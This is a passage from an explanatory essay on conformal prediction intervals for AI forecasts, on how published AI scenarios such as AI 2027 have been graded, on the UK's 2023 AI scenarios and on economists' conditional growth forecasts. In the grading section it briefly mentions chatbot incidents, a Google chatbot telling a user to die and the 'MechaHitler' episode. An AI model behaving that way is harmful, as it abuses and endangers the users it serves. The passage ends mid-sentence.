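The 90% is an average over many sets of past errors and many new cases, not the probability that a particular prediction set is right. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, says that nobody can state that probability for a specific set. The difference is obvious for an empty set, which is certain to miss, and for a set containing every scenario, which is certain to succeed.

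Coverage can also vary between kinds of question. Suppose two thirds of a forecaster's questions are about outcomes three months ahead and the rest are about outcomes two years ahead. If intervals of the same width contain 98% of the near outcomes and 74% of the distant ones, average coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but the intervals miss 26% of the distant outcomes.

Ideally, the coverage guarantee would hold for each case given its own details. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) explains why this is impossible without further assumptions when those details vary continuously. No past case matches the new one exactly, so past errors are informative about it only if we assume that similar cases have similar errors. Without that assumption, a method with a 90% guarantee of this kind would, for almost every case, have at least a 90% chance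 of giving an infinitely long interval. A weaker alternative is to sort the cases into groups and apply conformal prediction to each group separately. Each group then needs its own record of at least nine resolved cases for 90% coverage, so three time horizons would need at least 27.

There is also luck in the record itself. A forecaster whose 19 past errors happened to be small will get intervals that are too narrow, and will keep getting them until the record changes. Boman gives the distribution of the true coverage for a given record, which is a Beta distribution. When the cases are independent, the formula gives these results for a 90% target:

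| Past cases | One record in ten has true coverage below |
|---|---|
| 9 | 77% |
| 19 | 81% |
| 99 | 86% |

Duchi shows that the typical deviation is about √(α(1 − α)/n), so reducing it to one percentage point at 90% coverage would take about 900 cases.

### Fixing the number of scenarios first

Planners usually work in the opposite order. They first choose four or five scenarios and only then, if at all, ask how much of the future those scenarios cover. They can't answer by trying different coverage levels until one produces a list of the right length, because the 95% guarantee is an average over all cases, and the cases where the 95% set happens to contain four scenarios may be harder than the rest.

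Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, get around this by comparing the size of the new error with the average, where the usual method compares ranks:

E = new error / average of all n + 1 errors, including the new one

If the cases are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 errors has the same expected ratio to their average. The ratios always add up to n + 1, so each has an expected value of 1. A nonnegative quantity that averages 1 can be 10 or more at most 10% of the time, because otherwise its average would be above 1. By the same reasoning, E reaches 1/α with probability at most α. The set of all scenarios for which E would be below 1/α therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α. A modified form of this guarantee holds even if the planner chooses α after seeing the list, so the planner can raise α until only four scenarios remain and report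 the corresponding coverage.

Suppose a forecaster gives six scenarios probabilities of 35%, 25%, 18%, 12%, 7% and 3%, and a planner wants to keep four. We can use −ln p as the error, where p is the forecaster's probability, and suppose that 19 past errors averaged 1. The 7% scenario would have an error of 2.66, and the ratio of that error to the average of all 20 errors would be 2.66 / ((19 + 2.66)/20) = 2.46. The scenario is dropped when 1/α falls to 2.46, which happens when α is about 41%. The planner would then report about 59% coverage for the four remaining scenarios, to which the forecaster gives a combined probability of 90%.

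Most of that gap comes from the inequality, which has to hold for every possible distribution and is usually far too cautious. The method does better when the forecasts are sharp. Gauthier and colleagues tested it on handwritten characters with 62 possible answers, using 2,000 past cases and a model with 87.6% accuracy. In one example, a limit of five answers came with 93% coverage.

Even the 59% is approximate. The exact result is that the chance of a miss, divided by the α reported, averages at most 1. Gauthier and colleagues turn this into "coverage is at least 1 minus the average α", which is a good approximation when α varies little from case to case. Suppose instead that α is 10% in half the cases and 50% in the other half. The set could then be always right in the first half and always wrong in the second and still satisfy the exact result, since (0/0.1 + 1/0.5)/2 = 1. Coverage would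 be 50%, while the approximation gives at least 70%.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the limit on the number of scenarios depend on the case, so a planner could offer four normally and six in unusual times. It also shows how to estimate the average α. The planner treats each past case in turn as the new one, works out the α that case would have needed, and averages the results. For a fixed list length, independent cases and some conditions on the scores, the error of this estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The paper also derives a similar guarantee that is exact.

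A planner who always offers exactly four scenarios can estimate coverage more easily by counting. If the four likeliest scenarios contained the truth in 17 of 19 past cases, and the next case is exchangeable with those, then 17/19, or 89%, is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the four likeliest will contain the truth next time. The newer methods are worth using only if the planner wants a coverage figure that adjusts to each case.

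Ratios also help when experts disagree about which scenario came true. Each past case then has several errors, one for each expert's verdict. An earlier method averages rank-based results across experts and guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% when the target is 90%. Averaging the ratios keeps the guarantee at 90%, because the average of quantities with expected value 1 also has expected value 1.

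### What goes wrong with AI forecasts

AI forecasts have short track records. Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025 covered four benchmarks scored in percentages, and the median forecasts missed by 0.7, 7.1, 12.6 and 20 points. Four cases are just enough for an 80% interval, which here is ±20 points, the largest miss. A 90% interval needs nine cases and a 95% interval needs 19. Anyone who wants that many today will be tempted to add errors from other forecasters or other time horizons, and the coverage guarantee may not hold for such a mixture.

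Shared causes further reduce the effective number of past cases when those cases share something that the new one doesn't. A cause that affects the past and new cases alike is not a problem in itself. In an extreme case, all the benchmark forecasts for a given year miss by about the same amount, because they all depend on that year's pace of progress, and the amount varies independently from year to year. Nineteen errors from 2025 are then about as informative as one. The miss in 2026 is as likely to be larger as smaller, so an interval that should have 90% coverage has about 50%. The relevant sample size is the number of years, and 90% coverage would require nine.

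Changes in the speed of progress do the most damage to coverage. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) tested the ordinary method on Australian electricity data and found that coverage fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch. They note that coverage drops if errors are growing and rises if they are shrinking. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (2026) likewise warns that errors may tend to be larger after a shift, which leaves the sets too small. If AI progress accelerated, forecasters who extrapolate the old trend would probably produce sets that are too small.

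Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a test that can catch such a change while forecasts are still coming in. For each new error, calculate

p = (1 + number of past errors at least as large) / (1 + number of past errors)

then add the error to the record. Start with a total of 1 and multiply it by 2(1 − p) each time. (This is one of many possible multipliers.) If the cases are exchangeable, the total has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Suppose we start after 19 errors and every new error is the largest yet. The total passes 13 after four forecasts and 25 after five. So even if every miss breaks the record, it takes five resolved forecasts to reject exchangeability at this level, which for an annual survey means five years.

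### Giving recent errors more weight

If old cases resemble the new one less than recent cases do, they can count for less. Barber and colleagues give each past error a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, then rescale:

Share of error i = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

The rest, 1 / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1), belongs to the new error, which the method treats as infinitely large because it is unknown. The half-width of the interval is the smallest past error for which all errors up to that size have shares adding up to at least 1 − α. With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary method. Barber and colleagues prove that:

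Coverage ≥ 1 − α − (share₁ × d₁ + … + shareₙ × dₙ)

Here dᵢ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the probabilities would change if case i and the new case were swapped. It is zero when the cases are exchangeable, so unnecessary fixed weights do not reduce the guaranteed coverage.

Suppose a record has 10 recent cases like the new one (d = 0) and 30 older ones with d = 0.3. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most 30 × 0.3 / 41, or about 22 percentage points, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 68%. If each older case has a weight of 0.1, the loss is at most 3 × 0.3 / 14, or about 6 points, so the guarantee falls only to 84%.

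For gradual change, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past, so that the latest error has weight ρ, the one before it ρ² and so on. At ρ = 0.9, these weights add up to less than 9, however long the record. The unknown error, which has weight 1, therefore always has a share above 10% of the total, and a 90% interval is always infinite. For a finite interval, ρ has to be larger than the coverage wanted.

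With our 19 errors, even ρ = 0.95 widens the interval from ±20 to ±31 points. The unknown error has a share of 7.8%, and the oldest past error, which has the smallest share of the past errors, has 2.9%. Together these exceed 10%, so we can't leave out any past error.

The forecaster must also choose the weights without looking at the errors, and recent cases must resemble the next one. If progress speeds up just after the last case resolves, no set of weights will help, because every past case is a poor guide.

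Weights can also correct for a change in the mix of questions, an idea from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). If 20% of past questions looked two years ahead and half of the new ones do, each past two-year question gets a weight proportional to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the others 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This works only if two-year questions are as hard as they used to be, so it doesn't correct for an acceleration in AI development.

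### Adjusting after every miss

Gibbs and Candès take a different approach, *adaptive conformal inference*, which makes no assumption about how the world changes. The forecaster starts with the desired miss rate α and adjusts the rate used for the next set, αₜ, after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next set larger, and a success raises αₜ slightly.

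The long-run miss rate has to approach α because αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ drops below 0, the next set includes everything and can't miss, so αₜ goes back up. If it rises above 1, the next set is empty and must miss, so αₜ comes back down. Since αₜ moves by γ times the gap between α and the latest result, the sum of these gaps is also bounded. After T forecasts, the average miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ), where α₁ is the starting value.

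Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock-market volatility with a 90% target, comparing it with a version that held αₜ fixed. The fixed version failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to 90%. (They showed four stocks out of 12 and chose them because the fixed version failed clearly, but the adaptive rule did well on all 12.)

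Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more direct version, which adjusts the width itself:

next half-width = current half-width + η × (miss − α)

Suppose the target is 80% coverage, the starting interval is ±10 points, and η is 10. Each miss then adds 8 points to the half-width, and each success removes 2. After the fifth forecast, progress speeds up and the errors triple. For comparison, another forecaster keeps ±10 throughout, as someone with a long record from the slower period might.

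| Forecasts | Errors | Adaptive half-widths | Misses at ±10 | Adaptive misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 6, 3, 12, 5, 8 | 10, 8, 6, 14, 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–10 | 18, 9, 36, 15, 24 | 10, 18, 16, 24, 22 | 4 | 3 |
| 11–15 | 18, 9, 36, 15, 24 | 30, 28, 26, 34, 32 | 4 | 1 |
| 16–20 | 18, 9, 36, 15, 24 | 30, 28, 26, 34, 32 | 4 | 1 |

After the acceleration, the fixed interval's coverage drops from 80% to 20%. The adaptive interval misses three times in the first five forecasts and then returns to one miss in five. Its coverage over all 20 forecasts is 70%. If the pattern continued, it would be 78% after 100 forecasts and would keep approaching 80%, because the acceleration caused only two extra misses.

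The average recovers only because the intervals become three times as wide. A forecast of 60% now comes with a range from about 30% to 90%, which hardly narrows down a benchmark score. The rule was also least useful during forecasts 6 to 10, when a government would most have needed to know that progress had sped up. If the misses are all above the forecast, half of the added width is below the forecast, where it isn't needed. A forecaster can reduce this by running the rule on each endpoint separately, so that high outcomes raise only the upper endpoint, but a better forecast would help more.

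A guarantee of long-run average coverage is also weak. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that only this guarantee remains when changes may be large, sudden and of an unknown kind. A forecaster can reach any hit rate by mixing sets that include every outcome with empty sets, and the rule can drift towards that behavior. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that with a constant step size, the rule keeps swinging between covering too much and too little, even on stable data. With steps that shrink over time, the rule settles down if the errors do, but it responds more slowly to the next acceleration.

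The guarantee also says little until many forecasts have been made. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005, for which the gap between average coverage and a 90% target is at most 181/T after T forecasts. Guaranteeing an average within ten percentage points of the target therefore takes 1,810 forecasts, which is about seven years of trading days or 151 years of a monthly AI survey. With γ = 0.05 it takes 190 forecasts, or 16 years of monthly surveys, but the widths vary more from one forecast to the next. These are worst cases, and the average will usually get that close to the target sooner.

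Newer methods still need large sets to reach their target coverage. *Enhanced Multi-model Online Conformal Prediction* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes a method that switches between several image-recognition models as the data change and uses steps that shrink over time. On artificial data with 20 possible labels, its sets had close to 90% coverage but contained about 18 labels. On a harder test with 200 labels, its sets contained 165 to 169 labels, compared with 171 for an earlier method. Some of that reduction came from lower coverage, 88% to 89% instead of 90%.

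The 2025 paper on e-values sets a stricter goal, that all the sets in a long series should be right at once. It assumes that data arrive in batches and that the cases within each batch are exchangeable, but conditions may change between batches. In a test with 50 batches of handwriting, one per writer, the target was an 85% chance that no set would miss, and the observed rate was 94%, though some sets contained all 62 characters. Yearly waves of an AI survey seem like natural batches, but the method needs some cases from each wave to resolve before the forecaster issues a set for another case in that wave, which is impossible if all the questions resolve on December 31.

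### Which AI questions qualify

Conformal prediction suits questions that come up often, resolve soon and resemble one another.

| Question | Past cases available | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each new model on an established benchmark, forecast a few weeks before release | Possibly dozens a year | Yes, with more weight on recent errors, until scores approach 100% |
| An AI company's revenue next quarter | Four a year for each company | Partly: one company takes over two years to supply nine cases, and companies share causes |
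| Benchmark scores at the end of next year | One batch a year | Hardly: the questions in a batch tend to miss together |
| Which of three scenarios best matches 2030 | None | No |
| A scenario set for 2040 | None | No |

For the first kind of question, a forecaster could have a usable 90% interval within months and check it against new results soon afterwards. The interval's width would also be informative, since intervals that keep growing are a sign that the forecasting method no longer fits.

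A scenario set for 2040 looks 14 years ahead, so nine such forecasts made one after another would take 126 years to resolve. Starting a new one every year would be quicker, but consecutive forecasts would overlap for 13 of their 14 years, so their errors would have mostly the same causes. A planner could instead use the errors of old forecasts of nuclear power, aviation or the internet. That may be a sensible way to choose how wide to make the set, but coverage then depends on whether AI is exchangeable with those technologies, which can't be determined from the errors. A planner's "90%" for a 2040 scenario set is therefore a statement of belief, and no conformal method can guarantee that coverage.

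## How published AI scenarios have been graded

Nobody can yet check a scenario set for 2040, but some published AI scenarios include claims about 2025 and 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the one people have checked most closely, is a detailed story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding, then its AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". Unlike most scenario planners, Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were aiming for predictive accuracy.

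### One story from authors with many dates

In the AI 2027 story, a "superhuman coder", an AI that can take over the coding work of AI research, arrives in March 2027. The team's own forecasts were spread over many years. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives three later medians, 2028, 2030 and 2033. The 90th percentile is 2040 for the first and later than 2050 for the other two.

The median forecast of AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 over the course of the project. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the most plausible story it could write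 at that level of detail, knowing that any particular claim in it might be unlikely.

The team wrote the story one period at a time, which can make a scenario too fast even if each step is the most likely one. Suppose a story has three steps, each with a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. Picking the most likely duration for each step gives a total of 18 months, which has only a 22% chance. The most likely total is 30 months, at 43%.

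### From 15 predictions to 65%

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025 for the AI Futures Project, which produced the story. They gave each of 15 numerical predictions a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that actual progress matched the story's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. A simple version of the multiplier divides the actual gain by the predicted gain. For example, the story predicted that the top score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the multiplier was 2.5/13, or about 0.19.

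The graders then averaged the multipliers by category. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the exact method, and they reported "roughly 65%". Without grouping by category, the mean of the 15 predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, where growth was mostly on pace.

As an invented example, suppose progress on the seven compute predictions averaged 95% of the predicted pace, and the mean across all 15 predictions was 75%. The other eight would then average 57.5%. If compute were instead one of six equally weighted categories, and each of the other five averaged 57.5%, compute's weight would fall from 47% to 17% and the overall average would fall to 64%.

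Lifland and Kokotajlo had a good reason to prefer categories. They think most of the uncertainty about AI timelines is about what a given amount of compute can achieve, and they could measure capabilities directly. The choice also made their own scenario look worse. But they had published the scenario without weights, so another grader could have reported 84% from the same spreadsheet.

The difference matters because the graders used the multiplier to re-date the scenario. In the original, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, beginning 21 months after publication and ending at 33 months. At 65% of the pace, it would begin at 32 months and end at 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from May 2027 to mid-2028. The graders also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and after adjusting for that they put the takeoff between mid-2028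 and mid-2030.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The revenue prediction is the most impressive, because forecasters in the AI 2025 survey had expected far too little revenue for the same year.

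One result depends on which forecast we grade. METR measures the longest coding task that AI can complete with 80% success. That length grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the story's date. But the team's published graph contained an error, and the length grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph. Readers in 2025 saw the published curve, so there is a case for grading that one.

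AI speeding up AI research drives the events of the scenario, but the speed-up fell well short of the team's forecast. The team had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, so its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

The graders judged most of the story's verbal predictions to be on pace. For example, companies advertised agents as personal assistants but struggled to get many people to use them. Other predictions were harder to grade. The story depicts no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die, but the graders considered that year's "MechaHitler" episode just as extreme. They left the question open because a footnote in the story excluded behavior that users had prompted, and this episode was partly prompted. They also credited the story with describing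 how companies train models to follow a written specification, but admitted that this was already true when they published it.

### How the verdict moved in 2026

The authors' expectations changed as much as their grades did.

| Date | Grade for AI 2027 | Authors' own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Coding automation: Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
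| April 2026 | None | Coding automation: Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| July 2026 | About 75% (preliminary) | None |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | Coding automation: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead, on one measure | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027, according to all the authors |

Press coverage of the AI Futures Project's move to later dates included the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median to a date more than a year earlier.

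The August grade comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It is not directly comparable with February's because the graders had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. The grade could have changed even if the pace of AI progress had not. They found the story's early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", mostly wrong, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects. The biggest numerical miss was a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure, and Kokotajlo suggested that perhaps they should have left it out, because public attention doesn't determine how fast AI improves. Leaving it out is reasonable for a forecast of AI capabilities, but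 removing a miss after seeing it would raise the grade.

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the story on this measure. In February, the speed-up had been among the weakest results. The new result rests on an estimate for a single company, whereas the earlier grades averaged many measures, so it doesn't show that the story as a whole is five months behind reality.

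Others read the same evidence differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the story's projected task lengths with figures on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the story's tasks were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

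The authors had forecast performance on METR's tidy, automatically checkable tasks, while the figures from OpenAI and Google cover messier research tasks inside those companies. Naam's ratios therefore don't show that the authors misjudged METR's benchmark by a factor of 100. But the story depends on skill on the benchmark carrying over to real research, so the gap is a good reason to doubt dates that come only from extending METR's trend. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is about the speed of AI progress, not the length of the tasks AI can finish.

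### Outside graders and their categories

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found the story "substantially vindicated" and about a month behind schedule, since essentially everything due by August 2025 had happened by the end of September. If five months of predicted progress took six, progress ran at 83% of the predicted pace, which sounds worse than "one month behind". The check was also too generous, because the SWE-bench score predicted for mid-2025 had still not been reached in December. It acknowledged that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

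About a year after publication, an independent online tracker had sorted 53 of the story's predictions into six categories:

| Confirmed | Ahead | On track | Behind | Emerging | Not yet testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 13 | 9 |

The tracker's headline figure was that 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. Leaving out the nine untestable ones gives 27 of 44, or 61%, and leaving out those marked "emerging" as well gives 27 of 31, or 87%. All four percentages describe the same table accurately. Counting "on track" predictions also mixes results with forecasts, since a prediction for 2027 can be on track in 2026 and still fail.

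The tracker gives each prediction its own page, with evidence for and against, a history of changes and a statement of what would change its status. AI agents collect the evidence, and a person approves every change. These are strengths, but the tracker also calibrates some judgments against the AI Futures Project's grading, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

Its most interesting finding is that most of the predicted capabilities were arriving late, while several predicted developments in security and government came early. A single multiplier can't express that mix. For example, the story has an AI with dangerous hacking skills in early 2027, but Anthropic reported about a year earlier that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

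A similar scorecard covers *Situational Awareness*, the June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Two years on, the scorecard rated three of eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade and leave the United States with a lasting advantage. By mid-2026 the best open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones and much cheaper.

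Even this verdict depends on how the prediction is read. If Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, he was right. The grader chose the broader reading, explaining that the essay's policy advice depends on it. The grader also specified in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the question. Few other gradings of AI scenarios include rules like this.

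None of these graders compared the predictions with forecasts made by simple rules. One of Aschenbrenner's successful predictions was that computing power and algorithms would each keep improving at about their existing rates, which anyone could have predicted by extending a trend. The AI 2027 team also relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation for 2025 and 2026. On SWE-bench, a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5 percentage points, while AI 2027 missed by 10.5. To measure skill, a grader would have to apply such simple rules to every prediction and report how often the scenario beat them. The comparison might well favor AI 2027 overall, since Todd found that almost everyone else expected too little progress.

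### What a proper score would need

A pace of 65% can't be a proper score because it doesn't depend on how likely the authors thought the scenario was. Someone who gave AI 2027 a 5% chance of being roughly right would get the same grade for writing it as someone who gave it a 60% chance. A proper score would require the authors to divide probability among AI 2027 and rival trajectories.

Suppose two forecasters had considered the story alongside half-speed and double-speed versions of it, and had each said how likely each version was to be nearest to the actual pace. If distance is measured in ratios, the dividing line between the half-speed version and the original is the square root of 0.5, or about 71% of the story's pace.

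| Forecaster's probabilities (half speed, original, double) | Log penalty if the pace is 65% | Log penalty if the pace is 75% or 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 50, 10 | 0.92 | **0.69** |
| 75, 20, 5 | **0.29** | 1.61 |

The second forecaster wins if the grader averages by category, and the first wins if the grader averages individual predictions. The resolution rule should therefore be set in advance and specify the predictions, their weights, their data sources, how to treat missing data, and who decides cases like MechaHitler. AI 2027's two endings can't serve as rival trajectories because they share one story for 2025 and 2026.

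The authors' numerical forecasts come much closer to what a scorer needs. In August 2026 they published 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The outer two percentiles form an equal-tailed 80% interval, so we can apply the Winkler score, in years:

| Forecaster | 80% interval | Score if it arrives in December 2027 | Score if it arrives in January 2035 |
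|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 to April 2030 | **3.3** | 50.8 |
| Halstead | January 2027 to January 2050 | 23.0 | **23.0** |
| Lifland | June 2027 to October 2070 | 43.3 | 43.3 |

Lower scores are better, so Kokotajlo's confidence improves his score a lot if the date is early and worsens it a lot if the date is late. Someone would still have to establish what a company "would rather" do. The forecasts are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause could leave them unresolved.

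One of the team's probabilities has arguably been tested. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, put the chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November below 4%. If the 1.7 estimate is right, the logarithmic penalty is at least 3.2, compared with 0.7 for a 50% forecast. METR's range is wide enough that the true speedup could be lower. Still, this result is more informative about the model than any of the pace grades, because the team had committed to a probability that could score badly. Lifland and colleagues reported the failure themselves and looked for its causes.

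### The UK's 2023 scenarios in 2026

A set of scenarios should face a different test from a single story, which is whether it contained what happened. The 2023 set from the Government Office for Science describes 2030, so 2026 allows only an interim check. In brief, its five scenarios were:

- **Unpredictable Advanced AI.** Highly capable open-source models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents, but could also bring large benefits.
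- **AI Disrupts the Workforce.** Technology firms control capable but narrow systems. Businesses profit from automation, and the public reacts strongly against it.
- **AI "Wild West".** Many actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and malicious tools spread.
- **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge.** Highly general systems quickly become part of daily life, and one may be too general to evaluate fully.
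- **AI Disappoints.** Progress is slower than many expected, investors lose interest and uptake is mixed.

| Uncertainty | Evidence from 2026 | Closest scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times | Knife Edge, Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| Ownership and access | A few companies lead, but open models are only months behind | Knife Edge or Workforce for the leaders, Unpredictable Advanced AI for open models |
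| Safety | A model finds thousands of unknown software flaws, and METR finds it harder to measure the best models | Unpredictable Advanced AI, Knife Edge |
| Use | AI is spreading quickly in software work, but the survey measure of public concern has barely moved | Knife Edge, and the business half of Workforce |
| Geopolitics | Chinese models are about four months behind American ones, and China has not merged its AI projects | Wild West, loosely |

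The clearest result is that the AI Disappoints scenario was wrong about capabilities, which have already improved faster than most forecasters expected. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors could still lose interest by 2030.

The set does well on each uncertainty taken separately, but that was an easy test. The office wrote two extreme outcomes for each one, so almost anything that happened would fall between them. The present most resembles the Knife Edge scenario, but it also has the near-frontier open models of the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario. The office treated ownership as a single scale from concentrated to open, but by 2026 both ends were partly true at once.

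Whether the set contained the present therefore depends on how close a match has to be. An exact match was never possible, because the office left new UK government action out of the scenarios even though it called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. If a mixture of the five scenarios counts as a match, as the office's expectations suggest, almost any future would have fallen within the set.

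The office made a more testable forecast in its list of key findings. It wrote that a few large technology companies were likely to dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years, with more potential for change later. That has been correct so far. Although "likely" is not a numerical probability, a reader in 2026 could have found the forecast false.

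## Forecasts made conditional on scenarios

The UK's 2023 scenarios would have been easier to check if each had come with figures, such as the rate of economic growth it implied. Forecasters can supply these in two steps. They give each scenario a probability, then forecast other quantities on the assumption that the scenario occurs. An answer to the second question is a *conditional forecast*. The two sets of answers should combine into an overall forecast:

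Overall average = P(slow) × average if slow + P(moderate) × average if moderate + P(rapid) × average if rapid

If the scenario probabilities later change, a reader can recalculate the overall figure without new conditional forecasts. The design also shows whether two people's disagreement about growth comes from different views about AI or about economics.

### What economists expect in each scenario

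Karger and colleagues used this design for the US economy. They invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. Removing those who didn't meet the criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and region.

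Respondents gave a median forecast for each scenario and an overall median forecast that did not assume any scenario. For some quantities they also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast. The labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025. The fourth column of figures below combines the economists' scenario medians, weighting each by the average probability they gave that scenario (39%, 47% and 14%).

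| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |

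Even if AI surpasses the best human minds by 2030, the median economist expects slower growth than the United States had between 1951 and 1973, when it averaged about 4%. The reason economists gave most often was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. AI experts expect faster growth, with a median of 5.3% for the late 2040s under rapid progress. The economists are also very unsure, with an 80% interval of 1% to 7% for the same period and scenario.

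The 2050 forecasts are conditional only on the state of AI at the end of 2030. AI could progress slowly until then and rapidly afterwards, so the slow column doesn't describe an economy without advanced AI.

### Do the forecasts add up?

The weighted averages are close to the forecasts that economists stated directly, but this comparison is only a rough check because medians don't combine the way averages do. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to a scenario with exactly 2% growth and a 20% chance to one with exactly 7%. The weighted average is 3% but the person's overall median is 2%, so a coherent forecaster can fail the check.

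A group can also pass this check when its members' own forecasts are incoherent, because each median in the table may come from a different economist and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The researchers also contacted people whose answers conflicted and let them revise, which probably explains some of the agreement. The 0.7-point gap for participation in 2050 could reflect a real inconsistency or just the use of medians.

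Percentiles from one person allow a stricter test of consistency. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance, with median growth of 5% if it happens. This implies at least a 15% chance of growth above 5%. An overall 90th percentile of 4% would contradict that, because it leaves only a 10% chance of growth above 4%.

Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers to check whether their overall forecast was wide enough to include what they expected under rapid progress. Some forecasts were too narrow. The paper's text gives the share of economists' forecasts with this problem as 11% to 21%, depending on the question, but its table shows 6% to 16%. Among the public, the share reached 42% on one question. The fitted curves may have caused some of these failures, since people's beliefs need not follow a standard shape.

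### Two ways to disagree about growth

Suppose expert A expects average growth of 3.6% and expert B expects 2.4%. There are at least two possible reasons:

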